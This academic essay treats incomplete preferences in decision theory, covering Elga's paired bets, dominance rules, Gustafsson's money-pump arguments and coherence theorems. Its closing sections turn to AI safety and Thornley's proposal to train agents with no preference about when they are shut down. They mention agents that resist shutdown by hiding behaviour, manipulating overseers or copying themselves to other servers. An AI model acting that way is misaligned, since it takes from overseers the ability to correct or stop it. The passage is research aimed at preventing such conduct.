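Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used these bets to argue against imprecise probabilities. Elga's agent values every dollar equally but has only vague evidence about the event. For example, a stranger has pulled some toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, and the bets are on whether toothpaste comes next. If the agent's probability is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so the agent seems permitted to refuse either one. An agent with a precise probability would never refuse both, since the first bet is worth taking at any probability below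 60 per cent and the second at any probability above 40. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities. The same problem arises with a fair coin, where the probability is precise and only the agent's attitude to risk is unsettled.

### Four plans

The decision tree begins with the first bet and splits into two branches, one for accepting it and one for refusing it. Each branch leads to the second bet and splits again. That gives four plans:

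| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | 5 | 5 |
| Take only the first | -10 | 15 |
| Take only the second | 15 | -10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Taking both dominates refusing both. Taking only the first and taking only the second have the same prospect, which dominance doesn't rank against a sure 5 or a sure 0. So if the agent had to commit to a plan at the outset, the dominance-only rule would forbid refusing both and permit the rest. (Second-order dominance would leave only taking both, because a single bet gains just 2.50 dollars on average and carries risk as well.)

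The rule permits more when it is applied at each choice point. An agent that has refused the first bet may choose either a sure 0 or an even chance of -10 or 15. An agent that has accepted the first bet may choose either a sure 5 or the same even chance. If the agent also judges the first bet on its own, it may refuse that too. It can therefore refuse both bets without breaking the rule, and end up 5 dollars poorer than if it had accepted both, however the coin lands.

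*Combining Bets* (2008), a blog post about the same pair of bets, concludes that an agent can be permitted to refuse each of two bets without being permitted to refuse both. It also considers an agent who doesn't know that a second offer is coming. Refusing both is then much easier to excuse, because the agent never had the chance to compare the four plans. Elga's argument therefore assumes that the agent knows the whole set-up in advance.

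Some theorists accept that a fully informed agent may refuse both bets. Elga reports that Isaac Levi thought forbidding this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on an agent's judgements over time. Elga finds the permission absurd but admits having no further argument against it. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* objects that this is too little support for a premise that would refute the whole theory of imprecise probabilities. The paper also shows that at least one well-known rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version of the premise. The most permissive rules violate even that version, so this result does not help a defender of the dominance-only rule.

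### What foresight can fix

Whether the agent refuses both bets depends partly on how it approaches a sequence of choices. A *myopic* agent treats each decision as if it were the only one it will make. A *sophisticated* agent works backwards, predicting what it would do at each later point and taking those predictions into account now. A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and sticks to it, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

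The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates foresight with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. If he assumes he will carry out this plan, he sails unrestrained and ends up staying on their island forever. If he predicts that their song will change his mind, he has his crew tie him to the mast.

Myopia can cause trouble even for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose an expected utility maximiser counts each dollar lost as heavily as two dollars gained. It would refuse either bet alone, because an even chance of losing 20 units of utility or gaining 15 has an expected utility of -2.5. If it is myopic, it refuses both. If it has foresight, it sees that it would accept the second bet after accepting the first, to secure the 5 dollars, but would refuse the second after refusing the first. Its first choice is therefore between 5 dollars and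 nothing, so it accepts the first bet.

Foresight also helps an agent that judges options by their worst payoff, for the same reason. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the equivalent rule of comparing options by their lowest expected utility when probabilities are imprecise. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that an agent using this rule with foresight takes both bets. He adds that the rule has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

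But foresight only works if the agent can predict its later choices. Mahtani points out that under a permissive rule, knowing its own preferences and that it is rational isn't enough for an agent to predict those choices. The dominance-only rule has this problem, since it permits the agent to accept or reject the second bet whatever it did about the first.

The agent might still assign probabilities to its own behaviour. Let p be the chance that it would take the second bet after refusing the first, and q the chance that it would take the second bet after accepting the first. Dominance then forbids refusing the first bet only if p + q = 1. In that case the agent is equally likely to end up with exactly one bet whether it accepts or refuses the first, and if it doesn't end up with exactly one, it gets 5 dollars by accepting and nothing by refusing. An agent that would toss a separate coin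 to decide about the second bet meets this condition. But if p + q is greater than 1, refusing the first bet gives a better chance of winning 15 dollars, and if p + q is less than 1, refusing gives a smaller chance of losing 10.

*Self-regulation*, a more cautious kind of foresight, does better. As Gustafsson (2022) describes it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a self-regulating agent avoids any option after which it might permissibly complete a plan it would have rejected at the outset. Refusing the first bet is such an option, because the agent may then refuse the second too. Accepting the first bet is safe, because both plans that begin that way are undominated. The agent therefore takes the first bet and remains free to take or refuse the second.

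This seems to be the least objectionable way for a defender of the dominance-only rule to answer Elga. It depends only on what could still happen, and no rational agent ends up refusing both bets. Gustafsson objects that self-regulation can conflict with working backwards, but here working backwards usually leaves the first choice open. The answer is still somewhat arbitrary, because the agent may take only the first bet but may not set out to take only the second, although the two plans have the same prospect.

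### Whether a refused bet should still count

Another solution is to apply dominance to whole plans and require the agent to carry out an undominated plan. An agent that has refused the first bet must then take the second, even though neither taking it nor ending up with nothing dominates the other at that point. A policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has turned down has the same effect, because an agent that refused the first bet turned down a sure 5, which is better than nothing.

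Elga objects to such requirements using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the first bet and is now considering the second. In another, the second bet is the only one she is ever offered. The possible results and her beliefs are the same in both situations, so it is hard to see how rationality could require her to take the bet in one and leave it optional in the other. If breaking a plan would make her feel guilty, that could be a reason to keep to it, but then she would care about something besides money. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

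The objection rests on what Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. The sure 5 dollars was a good reason not to plan on refusing both bets. But once the agent has refused the first, it can no longer get the 5 dollars, and the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

The main argument for treating plans as binding is that agents who stick to them do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Michael Bratman holds that people need plans to achieve complex goals, and that there is rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further, and think a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best overall, even when this calls for an action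 that does not itself serve them best.

Gauthier and McClennen's view has a consequence that many people reject. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before it is time to drink, and you keep it either way. Gauthier and McClennen hold that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink the toxin, even though by then drinking it only makes you ill.

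Keeping a plan to take the second bet requires much less than this, because the agent does not prefer to refuse the bet and so never has to act against its preferences. Gustafsson considers this mild form of resoluteness, in which the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He replies that if the agent has no preference either way, it is still unclear what would be irrational about departing. That seems right about the second choice, but it gives the agent no reason to depart either, and an agent that habitually carries out its plans will never refuse both bets.

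People do seem to behave this way. *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) reports an experiment with a given sum of money and classifies most subjects as resolute and a significant minority as sophisticated. Few were myopic, or naive like the unrestrained Ulysses.

The agent could instead settle its attitude as it makes its choices. Elga considers a version of this for imprecise probabilities. The agent's probability starts as a range from 10 to 80 per cent, and refusing the first bet narrows it to between 60 and 80 per cent, so the agent then wants the second bet. Elga objects that refusing a bet isn't evidence, just as choosing to wear a poncho shouldn't make anyone more confident that it will rain.

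This objection is weaker for attitudes to risk, since an agent may settle those without new evidence. But the method backfires if the agent settles them myopically. An agent that refuses the first bet out of caution, and then adopts a cautious utility function to match, will also refuse the second bet, which has the same prospect. An agent with foresight can justify refusing the first bet only by adopting a utility function that ranks a single bet at least as high as a sure 5 dollars, and it will then take the second bet. Gustafsson would regard this as a concession, because an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid a bad result seems to have started with the wrong ones.

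Large enough background uncertainty would avoid the problem, because accepting either bet would then dominate refusing it. Background uncertainty with a Laplace distribution and a standard deviation of about 43 dollars is enough.

### A hundred independent bets

Dominance applied to whole plans rules out refusing both of Elga's bets, because the bets insure each other. Gains and losses should average out over many favourable bets, so a long enough plan might seem to require an agent to take them even when they don't insure each other. If it did, dominance applied to plans would bring back something close to expected value.

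Suppose the agent can take or refuse 100 bets, each on a separate toss of a fair coin, and wins 15 dollars or loses 10 on each bet taken. Taking them all gains 250 dollars on average. If the bets came as 50 pairs like Elga's, with the two bets in each pair on opposite sides of the same toss, taking them all would gain 250 dollars for certain and would dominate refusing them all.

With separate tosses, the agent loses money overall if it wins fewer than 40 bets, which has a probability of about 1.8 per cent. Refusing every bet guarantees at least 0, and taking them all gives only a 98.2 per cent chance of at least 0, so neither plan dominates. More bets make a loss less likely, but they also make the worst possible loss larger:

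| Bets taken | Average gain | Chance of an overall loss | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 50% | -10 |
| 10 | 25 | 17% | -100 |
| 100 | 250 | 1.8% | -1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | about 1 in 10 billion | -10,000 |

Refusing every bet remains undominated however many there are, because any plan that takes at least one bet could lose every bet it takes. This includes plans that take only some of the bets and plans that decide as the results come in.

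Almost stochastic dominance gives a different answer. A single bet has a violation ratio of 0.4 against refusing, while the series of 100 has a ratio of about 0.004. At the laboratory tolerance of 5.9 per cent, an agent that had to take all the bets or none could refuse a single bet but would have to accept the series of 100. Both almost stochastic dominance and Zhao's argument from larger series of decisions disregard the most risk-averse people, whose agreement ordinary dominance requires.

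### When repetition produces dominance

Repetition can sometimes make one option dominate another. Aubrun and Nechita (2007), in *Stochastic domination for iterated convolutions and catalytic majorization*, study when this happens. Let X and Y be two options, and compare the total from n independent draws of Y with the total from n independent draws of X. They prove that Y's total dominates for every large enough n if

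1. E[e^(λY)] > E[e^(λX)] for every λ > 0,
2. E[e^(λY)] < E[e^(λX)] for every λ < 0,
3. Y has a higher mean than X,
4. Y's best payoff is higher than X's, and
5. Y's worst payoff is higher than X's.

The theorem covers options for which all the expectations in the first two conditions are finite. Weaker versions of the five conditions, which allow ties, are necessary, so if Y fails any one of them, its total doesn't dominate for any n.

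The first two conditions require K_λ, the measure in Mu and colleagues' result, to be higher for Y than for X, so every agent with constant absolute risk aversion, or a constant taste for risk, prefers Y. K_λ adds up over independent draws, so an agent of this kind that prefers X to Y once also prefers n draws of X to n draws of Y, however large n is. For example, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion above about 0.033 per dollar refuses one of the 15-dollar bets and would also refuse a million of them, although a million would almost certainly make it rich.

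The condition on the worst payoff is the limit of these comparisons as λ falls towards minus infinity. Repeating an option n times multiplies its worst payoff by n. A single bet can lose 10 dollars and refusing can't lose anything, so the worst total from n bets is always lower than the worst total from refusing them.

Aubrun and Nechita's example of dominance produced by repetition uses two options that can't lose money. X pays nothing with probability 0.4 and 2 dollars with probability 0.6. Y pays 1 dollar with probability 0.8 and 3 dollars with probability 0.2. Neither dominates in a single draw, because Y is certain to pay at least 1 dollar but X is more likely to pay at least 2. After two draws, Y is never behind:

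| Total of at least | Chance with two draws of X | Chance with two draws of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | 0.84 | 1 |
| 4 dollars | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 6 dollars | 0 | 0.04 |

A third draw removes the dominance again, since X then has a 0.216 chance of reaching 6 dollars and Y only 0.104. Y dominates for every even number of draws, but for odd numbers only from nine upwards. Other pairs need far more draws, and Aubrun and Nechita show that there is no limit on how many a pair may need.

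Even a tiny risk can prevent dominance. If Y also had a one-in-a-million chance of losing a dollar, its worst payoff would be lower than X's, so Y would not dominate X over any number of draws.

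## Trading down in two steps: the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

An agent can lose money through a series of swaps even if none of them goes against its preferences. Suppose it has 50 dollars and can swap them for a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 200 dollars. If it does, it can then swap the gamble for 49 dollars. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the gamble above or below either sum, so an agent that applies the dominance-only rule to each swap separately may make both swaps and end up with 49 dollars when it could have kept 50.

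This is a *money pump*, a sequence of offers that leads an agent, by steps its preferences allow, to something worse than it could have had. The best-known kind exploits cyclic preferences. In an example from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, a dean has three contracts for a new professor, who prefers the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third. The professor pays 20 dollars for each swap and after three swaps is back to the original contract, 60 dollars poorer. The professor wants to make each swap, whereas the agent with the gamble merely has no preference against its two swaps and could stop after the first, so it is less clear that its loss reveals a fault in its preferences.

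The loss can be much larger than a dollar. Dominance doesn't rank the gamble against any sum strictly between 0 and 200 dollars, so the agent may swap 199 dollars for the gamble and then the gamble for 1 dollar. Background uncertainty reduces the possible loss. With a Laplace background whose standard deviation is 1,000 dollars, dominance fails to rank the gamble only against sums between about 93 and 107 dollars, so two swaps can cost at most about 14 dollars. A wider background narrows this range further but never eliminates it.

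An agent could protect itself by following Bewley's inertia assumption and swapping only for something it strictly prefers. It would then keep its 50 dollars. But if the second offer were 51 dollars instead of 49, the same rule would leave the agent a dollar worse off than if it had made both swaps, because it would have refused the gamble it needed to trade for the 51.

### Is the first swap irrational?

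Gustafsson credits the first case to Ruth Chang and accepts that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. After the first swap the agent may keep the gamble, and the other party has then only exchanged a gamble for 50 dollars. Still, an agent that makes both swaps has paid a dollar for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson argues that it must have gone wrong at the first swap:

1. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
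2. The second swap isn't irrational. By then the agent can only have the gamble or 49 dollars, and it has no preference between them.
3. So if the agent makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the gamble.

Under the resulting principle of precaution, an agent should keep what it has if the alternative is a later choice between a slightly worse version of it and something the agent doesn't prefer to that worse version. Here, the agent should keep its 50 dollars.

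Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged the first step. Suppose the agent is torn between a bold utility function and a cautious one. The bold function ranks the gamble above 50 dollars, and the cautious one ranks 49 dollars above the gamble. Each swap is then best according to one of the functions, but both functions rank making the two swaps below keeping the 50 dollars. The sequence could therefore be irrational although neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that if only the sequence is forbidden, the prohibition never guides the agent away from completing it. That seems right for an agent that considers only what it can still get, but an agent that remembers giving up 50 dollars has enough guidance to refuse 49.

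### Four offers that cost the cautious agent a dollar

The precaution principle protects the agent from the two-step loss, but Gustafsson designs another money pump that exploits agents who follow the principle. The agent again starts with 50 dollars and knows that it will receive up to four offers. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
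| First | 49 dollars | It receives the second offer |
| Second | 48 dollars | It receives the third offer |
| Third | The gamble | It receives the fourth offer |
| Fourth | The gamble, minus a fee of 1 dollar | It keeps 50 dollars |

Refusing everything would leave the agent with its 50 dollars. But suppose it reasons backwards and takes precautions:

1. At the fourth offer, it has no preference between 50 dollars and the gamble with the fee, so it might take either.
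2. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the gamble and the fee, which is worse than the plain gamble. It couldn't lead to anything the agent prefers to the plain gamble. So the agent would accept the third offer.
3. At the second offer, the choice is then between 48 dollars and the gamble, and the agent might take either.
4. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with 48 dollars, which is worse than 49, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to 49. So the agent accepts the first offer.

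The agent pays a dollar to avoid three further offers, even though it could have refused all of them. Unlike the two-step pump, this one is *forcing*, because the agent's reasoning requires it to accept the loss. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could extend the sequence backwards, with larger payments at the start, until the agent gives up a large sum.

The full argument for completeness has ten premises:

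1. A preferential gap between two options survives some worsening of at least one of them.
2. If a gap survives some worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.
3. A rational agent that knows the whole decision problem doesn't pay for something it could have kept for free.
4. It is irrational to turn down an option and then choose a worse version of it, if one knew both choices were coming.
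5. An irrational sequence of choices contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already irrational.
6. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. This is Decision-Tree Separability, which also featured in the dispute about Elga's bets.
7. Whether a choice, belief or preference is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact chooses later.
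8. A rational agent reasons backwards from its predicted later choices, at least at choice points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
9. An agent could face the four offers.
10. Preferences are irrational if, in some possible situation, they force an otherwise rational agent to violate a requirement of rationality.

The fourth, fifth and seventh premises serve only to establish the precaution principle, so anyone who accepts that principle directly doesn't need them. Gustafsson stipulates the first premise to distinguish gaps from indifference. He defends the second by arguing that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and that if this perplexity can remain when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is.

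Both premises hold for gaps in the dominance order when payoffs are in dollars. If one option is more likely to reach one payoff level and the other is more likely to reach another, subtracting a small enough sum from either option preserves this pattern. A defender of the dominance-only rule therefore can't answer the argument by claiming that even a tiny loss would close the gaps.

### Never going below what one has turned down

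The most promising escape is to reject the sixth premise. An agent can adopt the policy of never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. It may then keep the 50 dollars or trade them for the gamble, but if it trades, it will refuse to swap the gamble for 49 dollars.

The policy also protects the agent from the four offers. An agent that has refused the plain gamble will not accept the same gamble with a fee, so it knows it will keep its 50 dollars at the last offer and can safely refuse the third. It will also refuse the second offer, since an agent that has turned down 49 dollars will not take 48. The agent can therefore foresee that refusing the first offer leads to either 50 dollars or the gamble, so it has no reason to pay a dollar to avoid the later offers.

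An agent can follow this policy without acting against its preferences. Suppose it turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The policy would require a choice against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than X would have taken X. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can predict its own choices. Dominance is transitive, so the first assumption holds for the dominance-only rule.

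The policy makes sense only if the options are final results. Someone who turned down 1,000 dollars last year can still accept 50 dollars today, because the policy requires comparing everything they would end up with under each course of action.

Gustafsson considers a similar reply, in which the agent is certain that it will follow a tie-breaking rule and keep the gamble. He answers that this would block his argument only if breaking the rule were irrational. He argues that Decision-Tree Separability implies it isn't, since the 50 dollars are no longer available. He also considers whether the agent could refuse 49 dollars by reasoning that its first choice must have been rational, and was rational only if it now keeps the gamble. He rejects this for the same reason, because the agent's grounds for giving up the 50 dollars shouldn't matter once they are gone.

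Gustafsson's answer about the tie-breaking rule is less convincing for an agent that has good evidence it will follow the rule. Such an agent expects to swap 50 dollars for the gamble and then keep the gamble. If it later swaps the gamble for 49 dollars, its prediction was reasonable but false, and the first swap wasn't obviously irrational. Gustafsson accepts that which choice is rational can depend on what the agent believes it will choose later.

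Letting lost options matter differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, though the two may look alike. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive would prefer to leave. The agent that refuses 49 dollars has no preference between 49 dollars and the gamble, and uses the past only to make a choice that its preferences leave open. The sunk-cost effect is one of several supposed anomalies that *Choices without preferences* reconsiders by dropping the assumption of complete preferences.

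So Gustafsson's argument shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can't combine precaution with complete disregard for the options it has lost. It doesn't show that the incompleteness is the mistake. Someone who finds Decision-Tree Separability more plausible than incomplete preferences has a reason to accept completeness, but the money-pump argument doesn't show that Separability is more plausible.

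### Giving up 50 dollars to reach 51

The policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down isn't enough when the second offer is 51 dollars. An agent can keep its 50 dollars without breaking the policy, because it never turned down the 51 dollars. It turned down only the first offer, which it had to accept to get the second.

The agent therefore has to compare whole plans. It can keep 50 dollars, take the gamble and keep it, or take the gamble and swap it for 51 dollars. The third plan dominates the first, so the agent must accept the gamble. After that it may keep the gamble or take the 51 dollars, since dominance ranks neither above the other.

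This requires the agent to know that the offer of 51 dollars will come. Suppose instead that the offer has a 99 per cent chance of coming, and that the agent would accept it. Taking the gamble then gives a 99 per cent chance of 51 dollars, a 0.5 per cent chance of 200 and a 0.5 per cent chance of nothing. Dominance doesn't rank this prospect against a sure 50 dollars, so the agent may keep what it has. It may later learn that the offer would have come, but its plan wasn't dominated given what it knew when it chose.

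Someone might object that the agent has nothing to lose by taking the gamble, because it will end up with either 51 dollars or the gamble and considers neither worse than 50 dollars. This objection treats options the agent can't compare as if they were equally good. A general rule of preferring whatever is better in some cases and not worse in any would bring back the cycle that Francis and Gustafsson found among three gambles with the same prospect.

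The need for foresight is a more serious limitation in practice, because agents seldom know all the offers they will receive. But money-pump arguments also depend on foresight. As Gustafsson points out, an agent that loses to someone who knows more about what is coming isn't necessarily irrational. Its losses may be due to ignorance rather than to its preferences, and if it did foresee the offers, it could plan around them.

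### A rule that works for every decision tree

Both precautions can be combined in a single rule. At each choice point, an agent may follow a plan if

1. it prefers no other available plan to this one, or to any plan it likes equally well, and
2. it prefers no plan that was acceptable at an earlier choice point to this one.

If an agent has only the preferences that dominance requires, the first condition just means that its plan is undominated. In the 51-dollar case, this condition rules out keeping the 50 dollars. In the 49-dollar case, the agent rules out from the start any plan that ends with 49 dollars, and the second condition prevents it from changing its mind once it holds the gamble.

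A general proof shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, however large the decision tree. Instead of completeness or full transitivity, the proof requires only Suzumura consistency, which rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. The main step is to show that the agent never has reason to regret its plan. If it accepts a plan at the outset, it still accepts the rest of the plan at each later point, and it never comes to accept a continuation that it would have rejected at the outset.

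The result extends to trees where chance decides some of the branches, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards doesn't need the restriction on probabilities, but it still needs the second condition, because backward reasoning with the first condition alone doesn't always prevent the loss.

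The second condition violates Decision-Tree Separability, so the proof is compatible with Gustafsson's argument. The disagreement is over whether lost options may settle choices that preferences leave open. If they may, an agent can keep its gaps and never end up with a dominated result, but otherwise it can't always do so. Suppose the agent first chooses between two menus, one with 50 dollars and the gamble minus a dollar, the other with 49 dollars and the gamble. If it then ignores the menu it turned down, it may take the worsened option from the menu it picked, although the other menu offered the same option with a dollar more.

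### What the theorems about expected utility leave out

If completeness fails, much of the case for expected utility theory is in doubt. Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for transitivity and Independence, and a closely related argument for continuity, the axiom that rules out abrupt jumps in preference as probabilities change. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for Independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the one for continuity assumes all the other axioms. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson had already argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences, but works if their preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate.

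Some writers on AI safety have relied on a stronger claim. They hold that *coherence theorems* prove that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. They infer that sufficiently capable AI systems, which would avoid such strategies, will maximise expected utility. But the theorems they cite prove something else:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences have an expected utility representation if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates them.
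- Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well, but is otherwise similar.
- Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses. They show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can accept bets that lose money in every case. They restrict beliefs, and leave open whether preferences are complete.
- The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it takes complete and transitive preferences as its starting point.

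So no theorem on this list shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must have complete preferences. A money-pump argument is meant to fill this gap, but it needs premises like Gustafsson's ten, and a capable agent could easily violate the sixth, which requires ignoring options that are no longer available. An agent with a policy of remembering those options will follow it whether or not rationality requires ignoring them.

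### What past choices do to a gap

A different reason to expect gaps to disappear is that an agent that never chooses anything worse than what it has turned down becomes less flexible each time it turns something down. After giving up 120 dollars for the gamble, it refuses every sum below 120, as if it thought the gamble was worth at least that much. Its behaviour will look complete once every pair of options with a gap between them includes one that is worse than something it has turned down. That could take a very long time, or never happen, because there are so many pairs.

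If the agent knew about all the offers from the start, it doesn't really lose this flexibility. Suppose it can either take 50 dollars at once or move on to a choice between 51 dollars and the gamble. Once it moves on, we can be sure that it won't end up with 50. But it was never going to choose 50, and it may still take either of the other options. If it has already decided on the gamble, we can predict that too, but only because it is carrying out a plan it chose freely.

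Unexpected offers are different. An agent might exchange 50 dollars for the gamble without expecting a later offer of 49 dollars for it. The rule then requires the agent to keep the gamble, although it has no preference between the gamble and 49 dollars and never compared them when making its plan. That lack of preference no longer affects its behaviour.

For some kinds of incomplete preferences, there is a limit to how many gaps unexpected offers can close. If the options divide into classes, and two options are comparable only when they belong to the same class, the agent always remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes. But the dominance order doesn't divide options this way. A sure 300 dollars dominates both 50 dollars and the gamble, so it is comparable with each of them, but 50 dollars and the gamble aren't comparable with each other. The limit therefore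 doesn't apply to the dominance-only rule, and enough unexpected offers could close many of its gaps.

### Subagents that trade their vetoes

An agent might also have a reason to close its gaps deliberately. We can picture an agent with gaps as a committee of *subagents*, each with complete preferences, that makes a swap only if every member agrees. Suppose it has two members, one bold and one cautious. The bold one ranks options by average payoff, so it prefers the gamble to 51 dollars and 51 dollars to 50. The cautious one ranks them by worst payoff, so it prefers 51 dollars to 50 and 50 dollars to the gamble. The committee therefore prefers 51 dollars to 50, but has a gap between each sum and the gamble.

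Now suppose that half the time the committee holds 50 dollars and is offered the gamble, and half the time it holds the gamble and is offered 51 dollars. The cautious member vetoes the first swap and the bold member vetoes the second, so the committee ends up with 50 dollars half the time and the gamble half the time. If both members gave up their vetoes in advance, it would end up with the gamble half the time and 51 dollars half the time. Both members would gain, because the committee would hold the gamble just as often and have 51 dollars instead of 50 the rest of the time.

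The deal can work even if the two situations aren't equally common. If the committee starts with 50 dollars a quarter of the time and the gamble three quarters of the time, the cautious member can always give up its veto and the bold member can do so with probability one third. The committee still ends up with the gamble three quarters of the time, and with 51 dollars instead of 50 the rest of the time.

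Some AI researchers take this to show that agents with gaps will tend to complete their own preferences. A similar deal is possible in principle whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. If there are finitely many options and no such set of three, the agent can treat all its gaps as ties, and a utility function then describes its preferences. The same reasoning would apply to a market where traders make only exchanges that every party accepts and could gain by signing contracts in advance.

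The argument assumes that the members agree about how often each offer will come. It also assumes, oddly, that they plan ahead when they make the deal but would otherwise veto each swap without considering what it might lead to. An agent that plans ahead throughout can choose a good plan without first changing its preferences. This weakens the argument as a prediction about how a far-sighted agent will change its own preferences, but the argument still applies when a short-sighted agent is shaped by something far-sighted, such as a designer, or perhaps evolution or a training process.

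Even then, closing a gap isn't always an improvement. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between 50 dollars and the gamble, and it is in one of two equally likely situations that it can't tell apart. In the first, choosing the gamble would bring an offer to swap it for 51 dollars. In the second, choosing 50 dollars would bring an offer to swap it for the gamble plus a dollar. The agent would accept either offer. Whichever option it chooses, it has a one-half chance of ending up with a dollar less than it could have had, and committing it to one option doesn't reduce that chance. A designer has a reason to close the gap only if one situation is more likely or the improvement in it matters more.

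### Gaps that nobody can observe

The case for completion is stronger when the gaps in the agent's preferences come from dominance alone and the agent chooses a policy for many situations at once. Suppose there are finitely many situations and payoffs, the agent knows how likely each situation is, and it can randomise. Each policy then has a single overall prospect. Any undominated policy maximises expected utility under some strictly increasing utility function, by the same geometry that connects Levi's test with mixtures. Expected utility adds up across situations, so the agent's choice in each situation also maximises expected utility under that function, and the agent acts as if its preferences were complete.

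In the committee's two situations, the dominance-only rule forbids a policy of refusing both swaps. Without randomising, the agent has three policies left:

| Policy | Implied value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Refuse the gamble when holding 50 dollars, and take 51 dollars for it when holding it | At most 50 dollars |
| Make both swaps | Between 50 and 51 dollars |
| Take the gamble when holding 50 dollars, and keep it when offered 51 | At least 51 dollars |

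The agent may choose any of the three, so in one sense it keeps its gap. But once it has chosen, its behaviour fits a complete ranking. Defenders of incomplete preferences emphasise the agent's initial freedom, while critics reply that this freedom matters little if all its later behaviour follows from a utility function. Both sides accept this description of the agent's behaviour but disagree about whether it amounts to losing the gap.

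The usual test for a gap in an agent's preferences uses two choices. The first is between the gamble and 51 dollars, and the second is between the gamble plus a dollar and 51 dollars. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that takes the gamble in the first must also take the improved gamble in the second, so an agent that takes the gamble and then 51 dollars reveals a gap. But if the agent is equally likely to face either choice, this behaviour is dominated by taking 51 dollars in the first and the improved gamble in the second. Both plans give a one-half chance of 51 dollars, but the dominating plan otherwise gives the improved gamble instead of the plain one.

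This doesn't make the gap irrational. The agent avoids the dominated policy by judging its choices together, but the dominance-only rule doesn't require that of an agent that considers each choice as it comes. Gustafsson used Decision-Tree Separability as a premise against gaps, but here it supports them. Once the agent knows which choice it faces, the other is no longer available, and either option is permissible when the choice is considered on its own.

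The prediction that capable agents will lose the gaps in their preferences therefore has some support, though less than a theorem would give it. An agent that plans for a known range of situations, with known probabilities, has a reason to act as if its preferences were complete. That reason is weaker when situations are hard to foresee, or when the dollar or so the agent might gain isn't worth the effort of working out a complete ranking.

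An agent may also lose a gap easily because it has no reason to protect it. Agents usually resist changes to their preferences, since an agent that prefers 51 dollars to 50 would expect to do worse, by its present standards, if someone reversed that preference. But if an agent has a gap between 50 dollars and the gamble, and someone makes it prefer the 50 dollars, it will go on to choose the 50 dollars, which is acceptable by its present standards. Anyone who wants an agent to keep its gaps, as some proposals for training AI agents require, may have to give it a separate reason to do so.

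## Training AI agents to have no preference about when they are shut down

The best-developed proposal of this kind would train AI agents to have no preference about how long they run before humans shut them down. An agent that wanted to keep running might hide its behaviour, manipulate its overseers or copy itself to another server. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting a few seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give up something else they value to do so.

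Completeness is one of the conditions behind such results. If an agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, any improvement to the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any worsening gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Designers would have to make the agent exactly indifferent every time. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving the agent preferential gaps instead, because a gap can remain when one option improves.

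### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A *trajectory* is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The proposal's central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

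Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

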